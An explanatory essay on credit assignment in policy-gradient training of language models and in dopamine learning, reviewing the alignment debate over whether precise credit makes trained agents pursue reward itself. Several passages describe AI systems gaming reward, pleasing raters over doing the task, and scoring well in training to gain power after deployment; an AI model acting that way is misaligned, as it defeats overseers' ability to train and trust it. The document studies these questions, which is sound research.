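# Precision of credit assignment in policy-gradient training and in dopamine-based learning

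## What credit assignment is in networks and in brains

Credit assignment is the problem of determining which earlier actions, and which internal connections, were responsible for an outcome. Anything that learns from reward has to solve it, including a rat that finds food at the end of a maze and a language model whose proof turns out to be wrong. Brains and artificial neural networks solve it differently, so a network trained by reinforcement learning may learn more or less precisely from its rewards than a person does. This difference could affect which goals the network acquires. Some researchers suspect that more precise learning would produce agents that pursue reward itself, even when it diverges from the intended task, and that people mostly avoid this because their brains assign credit crudely.

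Tavakoli (2021), in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, describes reinforcement learning as learning which action to take in each situation to earn as much numerical reward as possible. In a now routine case, a language model receives a competition mathematics problem and writes a long solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the situation is the problem plus everything written so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the policy is the network, and its weights, the adjustable strengths of its internal connections, determine those probabilities. When the solution ends, a program compares the final answer with the known one and returns a reward of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. The whole attempt, from the first token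 to the reward, is called a trajectory, and a single reward given at the end is called an outcome reward.

These trajectories are long, and the learner gets only one number at the end of each. According to Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, an easy school problem takes about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averages roughly 23,000 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Trajectories are longer still when models browse the web or repair software. In one software-engineering set-up, they averaged 64 rounds of action and response, and about 131,000 tokens, before the outcome was known.

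### Which action, and which connection

Suppose the model gets the answer right. Those 23,000 tokens include a substitution that made the problem tractable, a slip that the model corrected, and a good deal of padding. Temporal credit assignment means dividing credit for the outcome among these actions. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, gives the example of working out which moves did most to win or lose a chess game.

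The model produced the substitution through a computation involving billions of weights, some of which contributed far more than others. Structural credit assignment is the problem of dividing credit for an action among the connections that produced it. The problem is the same in a brain, where the connections are synapses, the junctions between neurons.

Some authors call structural credit assignment "spatial". *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of learning rules in artificial and biological networks, describes a technique that turns the temporal problem into the spatial one by copying the network once for each time step, stacking the copies into one deep network, and tracing influence back through the stack. The technique works for influence that passes through the network's own arithmetic. It does not work for the mark on a mathematics solution, because the model draws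 each token at random from its probabilities and an outside program does the marking. The mark therefore can't be differentiated with respect to the tokens, and the learner has to find out by trial how its tokens affect the mark.

A learner can therefore be exact on one problem and crude on the other. This is true of the usual methods for training language models on outcome rewards. For any token in the solution, the training software can compute exactly how each weight affected that token's probability. But GRPO, a widely used method, gives every token in the solution the same advantage, a measure of how much better the attempt went than expected. Zhang calls this a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter trajectories. It can look absurd in a long task, where one wrong step in the third round makes the attempt fail and dozens of sound steps after it receive the same penalty.

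The opposite combination is equally possible. A learner might get accurate feedback immediately after every action, but only be able to send the same signal to all of its connections at once. The feedback would identify which action was good but give little information about which connections contributed to it, so the learner would strengthen whichever ones happened to be active. Models of dopamine from the 1990s work roughly this way. Whether brains or networks assign credit "more precisely" is therefore two questions, one about actions and one about connections.

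### Three things "precise" can mean

The word is ambiguous in a second way, which the earlier substitution illustrates. If the model had a 50% chance of reaching the right answer just before writing that line and a 60% chance just after, the line's true advantage is +0.10. The learner receives only the final marks, not this value.

The learner can estimate the advantage by subtracting the 0.5 it expected from the mark, which credits the line with +0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. No single attempt gives the true advantage, and four in ten have the wrong sign, but the average is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, the true advantage. The estimate therefore has no bias, which is the error that remains however many samples one averages. Its variance, the scatter that averaging shrinks, is high. The standard deviation of a single attempt is 0.49, almost five times the advantage. Averaging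 n attempts divides this by √n, so it falls to about 0.05 after a hundred attempts and 0.005 after ten thousand.

The marks could be replaced with a critic, a learned predictor that estimates the chance of success while the solution is still under way. If the critic credits the substitution with +0.04 every time, its estimates have no scatter but are always 0.06 too low. Up to about 67 attempts, this error is smaller than the typical error of the averaged marks. With more attempts, the averaged marks are more accurate.

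A biased estimate can be better than an unbiased one. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, argued for this with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses nine times in ten. One day the player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. A learner that relies on outcomes would conclude that the new position leads to victory, while one that relies on its own later prediction would conclude that the new position is also bad. The second learner is right if its estimate of the bad position was accurate, because the win came from luck after that position was reached. Sutton also described a case in which this method fails. If the bad position always leads to a win when it is reached from the new one, the old estimate is misleading and the outcome is more informative.

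The remaining sense of "precise" is granularity, or how finely the learner divides the credit. A single figure for 23,000 tokens is coarser than a figure for each token, but coarse credit isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose the model wrote a stock phrase a few lines before the substitution, and the phrase left the model's chance of success at 50%. The phrase gets the same +0.5 or −0.5 as everything else in the solution. Over many attempts, the pluses and minuses occur equally often and cancel, so the phrase's average credit is zero, which is correct because it didn't change the chance of success. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an online essay, describes this as the idea behind a family of methods that credit a reward to every action that came before it. Good actions still come out on top on average, but the estimate is much noisier.

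Fine-grained credit can be badly wrong. A critic that scored each of the 23,000 tokens separately could be mistaken about most of them. Zhang stresses this point for the newer methods, many of which take their fine-grained scores from a learned critic or from another model that acts as judge. These scores are predictions. Measuring what an action contributed requires restoring the exact situation before it, continuing once with that action and once with an alternative, and comparing the results over many repeats. Even then, the result depends on the alternative chosen and on how the model continues afterwards, so an action has no single "true credit" independent of the comparison. Zhang also constructs a case in which the learner cannot restore the situation and has only the text, the actions and the rewards. Those records fit a world where the action helps just as well as one where it hurts.

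### Two traditions

The engineering tradition grew out of two algorithms. One of them, backpropagation, handles structural credit assignment, which divides credit among a network's weights. After the network produces an output, backpropagation works backwards from it, layer by layer, and computes exactly how sensitive the output is to a small change in each weight. It does not determine whether the output was good, so a separate evaluation is needed.

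Reinforcement learning usually assigns credit with a policy gradient, an estimate, made from sampled behaviour, of how to change the weights so that expected reward rises. Actions become more probable when an attempt goes better than expected and less probable when it goes worse. These methods go back to *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), which called its algorithms REINFORCE. In Williams's basic set-up, every unit of a network makes random choices and receives the same single reward. Each unit adjusts its own weights according to how its choices and the reward varied together, without accounting for its effect on its neighbours. Williams proved that, with one common learning rate, these adjustments on average follow the gradient of expected reward exactly, so they are unbiased even though the shared reward is a coarse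 signal.

Williams then showed how to combine REINFORCE with backpropagation, which makes use of the network's known connections, while keeping the estimates unbiased. Today's training of language models inherits both this combination and the weakness that Williams reported. REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it succeeded, and the version for delayed rewards was slower still because it spread credit or blame "uniformly over all past times".

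The other tradition began with research on animals. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces it from Ivan Pavlov's conditioning experiments to a discovery by the psychologist Leon Kamin. Once a rat has learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns almost nothing about a second cue presented alongside the first. This is because the first cue already predicts the outcome, which leaves no surprise to drive learning. Closeness in time cannot explain the result, since both cues are equally close to the outcome. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 expressed this mathematically by making learning proportional to the gap between what the animal expected and what it got. But the model did not represent time within a trial, so it could not explain how credit gets from a reward back to an event well before it.

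Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a way to assign credit over time in the 1980s. Sutton's doctoral dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), addressed the problem, and his 1988 paper set out the general method, temporal-difference (TD) learning. A TD learner learns from changes in its own predictions without waiting for the result. In Sutton's example, a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday says 75%. The forecaster can already raise the estimate for days like Monday, before knowing whether it rains on Saturday. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had done something similar in 1959, but nobody had shown why it worked. Sutton proved for some simple cases that the predictions converge to the right values.

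TD learning, or something very like it, was later found in the brain. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that a small population of midbrain neurons sends to large parts of the brain. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared TD learning with recordings from these neurons in monkeys that got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired in a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment it was due, more than a second after the light. This is the pattern of a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the animal expected. Between 55 and 80% of the neurons showed such responses.

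A year earlier, *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) described how a brain might use such a signal. In the model, dopamine neurons can transmit only one number at a time, because so many inputs converge on them and their outputs spread so widely. Each synapse then changes according to that number and its own recent activity. Credit assignment in this model is fine in time but coarse in structure, roughly the reverse of credit assignment in language models trained on outcome rewards.

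Later experiments both supported and complicated this idea. In one described by Dudhabhate and Costa, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats, and the rats learned about a second cue that Kamin's effect should have blocked. This is good evidence that the signal causes learning rather than merely accompanying it. But dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and the activity of many does not resemble a prediction error at all. Dopamine also takes part in learning that involves no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the TD account substantially or to abandon it. Etter doubts that dopamine alone is enough, because a signal that is the same everywhere is probably not the main way the brain determines which synapses to change, and more likely works together with local signals.

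## The argument that networks assign credit more precisely than people do

Reward changes synapses in a brain and weights in a network, but knowing this doesn't tell us what the learner ends up wanting. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against the assumption, held by many researchers, that an agent trained on reward would come to want reward because training increases it. Turner had believed this throughout a doctorate on reinforcement learning. Turner used examples of how people learn to support the argument, and the claim that networks assign credit more precisely than people do entered the debate as an objection to applying such examples to machines.

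### Why reward might not produce a desire for reward

Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The taste of a bite releases reward in the brain. Credit assignment then identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. These might include the thought that seeing friends would be fun, the knowledge that the pizza shop was nearby, and the routine for getting out a wallet after ordering. None of these is about reward, so the person becomes keener on pizza with friends without becoming keener on reward itself.

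Suppose instead that the person ate the pizza because it would activate their "reward circuitry". Credit assignment would correctly identify this thought as a cause of the reward and strengthen it. With enough repetition, the person would start doing things for the sake of reward. Turner calls such an agent a "reward optimizer", meaning that it reliably chooses the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. The extreme case is wireheading, or stimulating one's own reward system directly instead of doing what normally activates it. According to Turner, the most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already be acting on thoughts about reward.

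Turner also describes an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the AI to recognise the trash and grab it. Later the AI learns that the button changes its own network. Nothing in its past has strengthened a wish for the button to be pressed, so Turner sees no reason why it would press the button itself. An AI that cares about trash would also want to avoid pressing it, because if it kept reinforcing itself for pressing buttons, it would stop putting trash away.

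Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. They learn to care about things such as their dogs, and they don't want to become people who no longer do. But a learner that stumbles on the button early, before it can foresee the effect, might well become addicted, and Turner compares keeping the button out of its reach to keeping cocaine out of a crib.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people do not mainly pursue it. Turner's reply works best when doing the task well always earns the most reward, but in practice there are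 often at least slight exceptions. For example, a model that learns from human ratings can often score a little higher by working out what the rater will like than by doing the task well, and training then favours wanting high ratings over wanting to do the task well.

Turner conceded from the start that people care about reward to some extent, since most would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure unless they were really hungry. Turner expected trained agents to have similar but secondary desires for reward. The essay also allowed that training on a broad range of tasks might favour reward-seeking. If an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks could strengthen its thoughts about reward, but only the mazes would strengthen its maze-solving.

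Turner later narrowed the essay's case by correcting its account of what a policy gradient strengthens (November 2022) and restricting its claims to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE (September 2023). A model-free method adjusts behaviour directly from past rewards, while a model-based one learns to predict the consequences of actions and uses those predictions to choose between them.

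In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) made a further change, keeping the main conclusion but withdrawing one argument for it, that a learner forms its main goals before it knows anything about reward. This may be true of people, who come to love their friends long before they hear of dopamine. But a language model has already read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, by the time reinforcement learning starts, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

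The claim may not hold even when it is restricted to model-free methods, because these can produce a network that tracks reward itself. An answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), an online discussion, describes a network that repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If that is the left lever, REINFORCE trains a simple network to pull it, and the network keeps pulling it even if the reward moves to the right lever after training. But if the network can see its past rewards, and the reward switches sides many times during training, it can learn to change levers after about five failures, even with its weights frozen afterward.

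This is a good reason not to infer a network's goals from the type of algorithm that trained it. It is weaker evidence that the network has reward as its goal, because the task is to find the lever that gives reward. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer requires separating the pursuit of reward from doing the task, and the example doesn't separate them.

### Hubinger's objection

In June 2022, the month before Turner's essay appeared, Turner discussed the human case online with Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Hubinger took Turner to be assuming that the brain is very bad at credit assignment. Under this assumption, the brain cannot tell which high-level goals led to an action, so it credits only the thoughts directly related to what the person is doing at the time. Hubinger found this plausible for humans but guessed it would not be true of advanced AI.

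In the pizza example, the bite followed from a decision to go out, which may have followed from a general aim, such as having whatever kind of evening feels best. If credit reaches only the thought "the slice is near my mouth", the general aim does not change. But if credit also reaches the aim, every success it leads to strengthens it. An aim that reliably leads to reward could then gradually replace more specific ones.

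Turner denied assuming that the brain's credit assignment is this bad, and asked Hubinger to explain the mechanism by which better credit assignment would work. The denial fits Turner's other writing. In the essay, credit assignment credits thoughts about reward whenever they contributed. It also reaches well beyond the current action in an example from Turner and Quintin Pope's work on human values, retold in *Shard Theory*, an essay on whether their view is true of humans. A baby that enjoys juice learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and eventually to think about where it might be.

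Turner and Hubinger could therefore agree that credit assignment affects high-level goals and still disagree about the result. For Turner, the result depends on which goals the learner already has. If it never acts for the sake of reward, even perfect credit assignment cannot strengthen that motive. Hubinger's objection is stronger if the learner already has a faint motive of this kind, because precise credit assignment could then strengthen it specifically. Hubinger does not explain in the comment where the motive would come from, although a language model's training text is one possible source.

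Turner and Ajeya Cotra also disagreed about who had to supply an explanation. Turner wanted to know how training would produce a desire for reward. In the *Appendices* to an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra expects a powerful model to "play the training game", meaning that it does whatever scores well, whether or not its trainers intended it. Cotra argues that people who expect otherwise have to explain why, because they are claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short of the best-scoring solution.

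Cotra also said it would be persuasive if researchers took a model that can recognise red, rewarded it for approaching red objects, and correctly predicted that it would go to purple ones instead. They would have to make many such predictions successfully. It would not be enough to say that training is imperfect or that brains are crude, because neither remark specifies the direction of the errors.

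### An example with two strategies

David Lorell later tried to supply the story Turner had asked for, noting that Hubinger had not endorsed it. Lorell pictures a mind in which strategies choose tactics and tactics choose actions. When an action earns reward, a good credit-assignment system passes credit to the tactic and then to the strategy. Strategies that lead to more reward therefore grow at the expense of the others, and Lorell suggests that those aimed directly at reward might lead to the most.

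People could escape this in two ways. Reward might refine only their tactics, while some other process determines their strategies. Or reward might reach some strategies more reliably than others. Lorell illustrates the second possibility with a made-up person who has two strategies for feeling physically good. The person can stay in and take the most enjoyable drug available, or skip the drug and text a favourite friend.

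In Lorell's example, the brain is well wired for social thoughts, so contact with the friend triggers credit assignment every time. It is poorly wired for solitary thoughts, so the signal often gets lost. Lorell uses symbols for the amounts, but suppose the drug gives 5 units of pleasure a day, the friend gives 4, and the drug gets credit on only one day in five.

After 30 days of each, the drug has given 150 units of pleasure but received credit for an average of only 30. The friend has given 120 and received credit for all of it. The person therefore becomes more sociable, even though the drug felt better. To receive more credit than the friend, the drug would have to give more than 20 units a day, five times what the friend gives. Lorell allows that heroin might do this, or that the person's friends might be dull enough for a drug to receive more credit anyway. If no signals were lost,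 the drug would receive more credit even if it gave only slightly more pleasure than the friend.

The friend wins because the brain loses more of the drug's credit than of the friend's. This is bias, so more experience would not correct it. The result changes if the brain is equally unreliable for both strategies:

| Strategy | Pleasure over 30 days | Average credit if only the drug's signal is lost four days in five | Average credit if both signals are lost four days in five |
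|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| Friend | 120 | 120 | 24 |

Equal losses make learning slower and less certain, but they don't change which strategy is eventually favoured. Both strategies get a fifth of the credit they earned, so the drug keeps its lead of five to four. If the losses are random and independent, the drug has more credit in only about 65% of cases after 30 days of each strategy, but in 93% after a year of each and 99% after 1,000 days.

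People don't give each strategy an equal trial, however, because they repeat what has worked. Someone whose brain happened not to credit the drug in the first few weeks might give it up for good. Noise can determine an individual's habits in this way, but it can also work against the friend, and across many people the drug would still become the habit more often.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. If the brain lost credit for social pleasures more often than for solitary ones, crude credit assignment would produce more drug-taking than exact credit assignment would. The argument therefore needs evidence that the brain's errors fall mainly on strategies that pursue reward, not just that brains are less precise than networks. Lorell's invented wiring doesn't provide that evidence.

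We can also infer little about motives from the example. The person might take the drug because they expect reward, which would make them a reward-seeking agent. Or they might simply crave that drug and turn down an equally rewarding substitute, in which case they aren't one. Exact credit would strengthen the drug strategy in both cases, provided it earns more reward.

### How much people can tell us

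Lorell assumes that people's brains assign credit badly, and that this is why people don't chase reward. Seth Herd, whose neuroscience research dealt largely with dopamine, offered a different explanation in *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Herd thinks people do optimise for reward, but badly.

People don't always seem to pursue reward strictly. Some sacrifice their lives for others, and most say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would simulate a life of maximally rewarding experiences. Herd suggests that people are estimating future reward, but very roughly, by imagining a few vivid outcomes and more or less averaging how good or bad each one feels. Someone considering the machine pictures the family they would leave behind, and this one painful image outweighs years of pleasure that are harder to imagine. Herd expects more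 capable people, and AI systems that plan, to estimate reward more accurately and pursue it more strictly.

The weakness that Herd describes arises when a person compares future options, whereas credit assignment happens after an outcome and determines what the person learns from it. These abilities can vary independently, so a brain could assign credit for yesterday's meal perfectly and still be poor at imagining a life inside the machine. If Herd is right, AI would pursue reward more strictly because it plans better, which could happen without any improvement in credit assignment.

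Herd's prediction about people is doubtful. Another participant replied that any such effect would be weak, since some very rational and capable people do the opposite when choosing between reward and other things. Herd knew of no study that directly tested whether people optimise for reward, and was unsure how to run one.

Herd also pointed out that people often use model-based learning, especially for important decisions. Turner's claim, as restricted in 2023, therefore doesn't cover them. The pizza example can still illustrate how reward might strengthen thoughts about the world, but people's reluctance to wirehead is not a direct test of what model-free training does to a network.

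Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected more broadly to using people as evidence. In a comment on Turner's essay, he argued that much besides reinforcement learning seems to shape human brains. The details of people's fear of death, or of their desire for their children to succeed, don't look like products of learning from an internal reward. If these motives have other sources, people could fail to pursue reward for reasons unrelated to how reward-based learning works.

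Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied that any program for a model-based reinforcement-learning agent also contains a lot besides reinforcement learning. One part learns to predict the world and another calculates reward, yet people still call the whole program a reinforcement-learning agent. Byrnes thinks the reward people receive during their lives has an outsized influence on their goals, though not the only one. Turner said the essay did not claim that people are purely reinforcement learners.

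Culture also complicates the comparison between networks and people. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), an essay on predicting the motives of AI systems, attributes a huge amount of human motivation to cultural evolution. A person who refuses a drug may be drawing on a religious rule or a parent's warning rather than their own experience of the drug, so it is hard to tell from the refusal how precisely their brain assigns credit.

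Given these objections, people's indifference to wireheading is weak evidence that AI will share it or that crude credit assignment is what protects people. Christiano's main reason for expecting AI to pursue reward did not depend on the comparison with people. A system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so Christiano expected gradient descent to favour the first approach over time.

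### The premises

Hubinger's remark was only a couple of sentences long, and it did not separate credit among actions from credit among connections. Spelled out in full, the argument that networks will lack a protection people have needs four premises:

1. **Exact structural credit.** Policy-gradient training determines exactly how much each weight contributed to each action.
2. **Exact temporal credit.** It also determines accurately how much each action contributed to the final reward.
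3. **A cruder brain.** The human brain does at least one of these things much less precisely, and its errors keep credit away from goals aimed at reward.
4. **A step from precision to reward-seeking.** More precise credit makes a learner more likely to become a reward-seeking agent.

One of the first two premises can hold without the other, as in GRPO, which could trace a token back to a high-level goal in the network without determining whether the token helped.

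If the third premise is false, AI systems might still come to pursue reward, but the contrast with people would no longer be a reason to expect it. The premise also has to cover the direction of the brain's errors, because evenly spread noise would only briefly keep people from coming to pursue reward.

The fourth premise could be false even if the other three were true. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that very different motives can produce identical behaviour in training. A model might solve a problem because it wants reward, because it wants power later and needs to score well to be deployed, or because it has narrower habits that happen to score well. Identical actions receive the same reward, so measuring each action's contribution more accurately would not favour one motive over another.

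Precision could matter more where the motives lead to different actions. Cotra expects this to happen often in varied training, because a model that works out how to maximise reward in each new situation should do better than one that relies on old habits. Its advantage should grow as unfamiliar situations become more common. If so, a learner that could detect small differences in reward would have more opportunities to reinforce this reasoning, provided the model had already started to use it.

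## How backpropagation divides credit among a network's weights

For each action, policy-gradient training multiplies the action's advantage by how much a small change in each weight would have altered the action's probability. Backpropagation computes this effect of the weights exactly, but the learner can usually only estimate the advantage. The premise that networks assign structural credit exactly concerns what backpropagation computes, and it holds only if "credit" means sensitivity to small changes.

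### Deriving the policy gradient

Consider a network that makes a single choice. It takes action a with probability π(a), which depends on the weights, and the action earns an average reward of r(a). The network's expected reward is

J = Σ π(a) r(a)

where the sum runs over all possible actions. To raise J, the learner needs its gradient, ∇J, which lists the slope of J with respect to every weight. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so

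∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

The learner can't compute this sum directly, because it would need the reward for every action, including those the network didn't take. But the rule for differentiating a logarithm makes ∇π(a) equal to π(a) ∇log π(a), which gives

∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a)

This is an average over the network's own actions, so the learner can estimate it by letting the network act and recording the rewards.

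Subtracting a fixed baseline, b, from every reward doesn't change the average. The extra term is b times the sum of ∇π(a) over all actions, and that sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. If b is the expected reward, then r(a) − b is the advantage, A(a), and the policy gradient becomes

∇J = E[A(a) ∇log π(a)]

where E stands for the expected value.

A language model generates thousands of tokens in each trajectory. Lambert's online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the gradient for this case. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the weights. Computing the gradient therefore requires only ∇log π for each token and a score to multiply it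 by, with no information about how the marking program works.

Lambert describes ∇log π as the direction in which to move the weights to make an action more likely, and the score as a single number for how good the outcome was. For any one action, the score multiplies every weight change by the same amount, so it can change their size or reverse their signs but can't alter the proportions between them. When the advantage is used as the score, an error in it therefore changes the amount of credit without changing how backpropagation divides that credit among the weights.

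### One reward and two units

Suppose a small network solving a mathematics problem chooses between the words "expand" (probability 0.5), "substitute" (0.3) and "factor" (0.2). It writes "substitute", and the advantage is +1.

Like a language model, this network computes a score for each word and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. The derivative of the chosen word's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 minus its probability, and the derivative with respect to any other word's score is the negative of that other word's probability. The three output signals are therefore −0.5 for "expand", +0.7 for "substitute" and −0.2 for "factor".

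Backpropagation sends these signals back through the connections that produced the scores. Unit A, in the layer below, connects to the three words with weights of 1, 2 and 0. Its signal is (1 × −0.5) + (2 × 0.7) + (0 × −0.2) = +0.9. Unit B has weights of 2, 0 and 1, so its signal is (2 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.7) + (1 × −0.2) = −1.2. The update makes unit A more active in similar situations and unit B less active, because B mostly raises the score of "expand". A learner that could only broadcast the reward, as dopamine neurons do in the models from the 1990s, would send +1 to both.

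Backpropagation calculates each weight's share of the credit by multiplying the receiving unit's signal by the slope of that unit's response and the activity arriving on the connection. If unit A has a signal of 0.9 and a slope of 1, a connection carrying an activity of 0.5 gets a share of 0.45. A connection from a silent input gets none. Backpropagation repeats this calculation in every layer, so one backward pass gives every weight its own share.

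These figures are exact for the word the network sampled, but they still vary around the gradient of expected reward. Suppose only "substitute" leads to the right answer, which earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is 0.3, so the advantage is +0.7 for "substitute" and −0.3 for the other two words.

| Word written | Probability | Advantage | Signal to unit A | Signal to unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
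| "expand" | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.03 | −0.24 |
| "substitute" | 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.63 | −0.84 |
| "factor" | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.33 | +0.06 |
| Average | | | +0.27 | −0.36 |

When the network writes "factor", unit B gets a small push in the wrong direction because the learner has sampled only one of the three words. This happens even when backpropagation and the advantage are both correct. In practice, the learner also has to estimate the advantage, which adds more scatter.

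A quicker way to find the averages is to start from the expected gradient for each score. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026), a theoretical paper about training models to backtrack, gives this gradient as the number of times the model reaches the point where it chooses the action, times the action's probability, times its advantage. For "substitute", this is 1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = +0.21. The gradients for the other two words are −0.15 and −0.06. Passing these three numbers back through the connections gives the averages for A and B.

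A gradient is also exact only for infinitely small changes, but training takes steps of a finite size. Kaddour (2026) points out in *Target Policy Optimization* that standard policy-gradient methods determine at once which outputs should become more probable and how the weights should move to achieve it. The probabilities can therefore overshoot or undershoot, depending on the learning rate and other settings. Kaddour instead sets target probabilities first and then fits the network to them.

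### Learning by jitter instead

A network can also learn from reward without backpropagation, by trying small random changes and keeping those that help. Node perturbation adds random jitter to each unit's input, then changes the weights to reproduce the jitter if performance improved, or to oppose it if performance got worse. Weight perturbation works the same way but adds the jitter to the weights. Both methods follow the gradient on average when the jitter is small. Williams's basic version of REINFORCE relies on the same principle.

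The drawback of weight perturbation is that its credit estimates are noisy. Suppose 1,000 weights jitter at once and performance improves. The method credits each weight's jitter with the whole improvement, although the other 999 weights caused most of it. If all the weights matter equally, the scatter in each weight's credit is about √1,000, or 32, times the correct credit. With a million weights, it is about 1,000 times the correct credit. Averaging over n trials divides the scatter by √n, so the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of weights. For node perturbation, it grows in proportion to the number of units, and a network has far fewer units than weights.

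In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung calculated how fast three methods train a network with one layer of weights, N inputs and M outputs to imitate another network. When each method uses its best learning rate, following the exact gradient is M times faster than node perturbation, which is N times faster than weight perturbation. For one of their simulated networks, with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, these ratios imply that node perturbation would take about 25 times as long as the exact gradient, and weight perturbation about 500 times as long. They caution in the 2005 journal version that the ratios depend on the inputs and the task.

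The three methods differ in maximum learning speed, but Werfel and colleagues also found that they learn equally fast if the learning rate is low enough. Jitter in most directions then has almost no effect on performance, and only the part along the gradient matters. At maximum speed, the perturbation methods take longer than the exact gradient but reach nearly the same solution. They stop slightly short of the best one, by an amount that shrinks with the size of the jitter. If the brain assigned structural credit this way, the noise would slow people's learning but, without a bias, would not permanently protect them against reward-seeking.

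Weight perturbation sometimes learns as fast as node perturbation. Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022), in *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, studied tasks that last for many time steps and end with a single score, such as producing a sequence of movements. Node perturbation needs fresh jitter at every step, so in a longer task it has to separate the effects of more random changes. Weight perturbation keeps the same jitter until the score arrives. When a simple network learned a single sequence, the two methods were equally fast, but only node perturbation's final error grew with the length of the task.

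The speed in this case depended on the number of independent patterns in the inputs, not the number of weights. With few patterns, many settings of the weights solve the task, and noise in the irrelevant weights does no harm. Werfel and colleagues had studied the opposite case, in which each trial was a single step with a new random input and only one setting of the weights was right. In that case, weight perturbation disturbed every weight, but each trial gave information about only a few combinations of them. Züge and colleagues' formulas approximately reproduce the earlier ratios for that case.

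Even so, jitter is a slow way to train networks with several layers. Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad (2023), in *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, cite an estimate that ordinary node perturbation needs 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as backpropagation. They made it far faster, partly by removing correlations between the inputs to each layer. When two inputs always rise together, it's hard to tell which of them affected the result. Their version rivalled backpropagation in some image-recognition experiments.

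Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, compared the two methods on a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, using experiments from a 2023 master's thesis. After ten passes through the training images, a network with one hidden layer scored 90.2% with weight perturbation and 97.4% with backpropagation. Weight perturbation needed at least tens of thousands of passes to reach about 97%. When trained with weight perturbation, networks with five hidden layers often became unstable and never caught up with backpropagation.

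A learner might also obtain fairly precise structural credit by learning how to assign it. *Learning to Solve the Credit Assignment Problem* (Lansdell, Prakash and Kording, 2019) proposes a hybrid method in which each unit learns by trial and error to approximate the gradient that backpropagation would have given it. The hybrid matched gradient-based learning on the networks tested. A learner's lack of backpropagation therefore doesn't show that its structural credit is crude.

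### Sensitivity is not causation

A unit's gradient is the rate at which the action's probability changes with very small changes in the unit's input. To measure how far the unit was responsible for the action, we would have to remove it and see how the probability changed, and this can give a very different result from the gradient.

Suppose the network also has a unit C that connects only to "substitute", with a weight of 3. Its activity is the tanh of its input, which levels off at 1 as the input rises. With an input of 5, its activity is 0.9999, so it adds about 3 to the score for "substitute". Without C, the probability of writing the word would have been about 0.02 instead of 0.3, so C was largely responsible for the choice. But the slope of tanh at an input of 5 is only 0.00018, so the weights that feed C get almost no credit.

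Another unit, D, has the same outgoing weight as C but an input of 0. Its activity is also 0, so it contributed nothing to the choice, but its slope is 1. If the same activity arrives on both units' incoming connections, the weights that feed D get about 5,500 times as much credit as those that feed C.

Backpropagation still strengthens unit C's connection to "substitute", because the credit for an outgoing weight depends on the unit's activity and not on its slope. But the conditions that activate C hardly change. Unit D's outgoing weight, by contrast, stays the same while its incoming weights change.

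Similarly, the weights that make a word very probable get little credit for the reward that follows it. If the probability of "substitute" had been 0.99, its output signal would have been +0.01 instead of +0.7.

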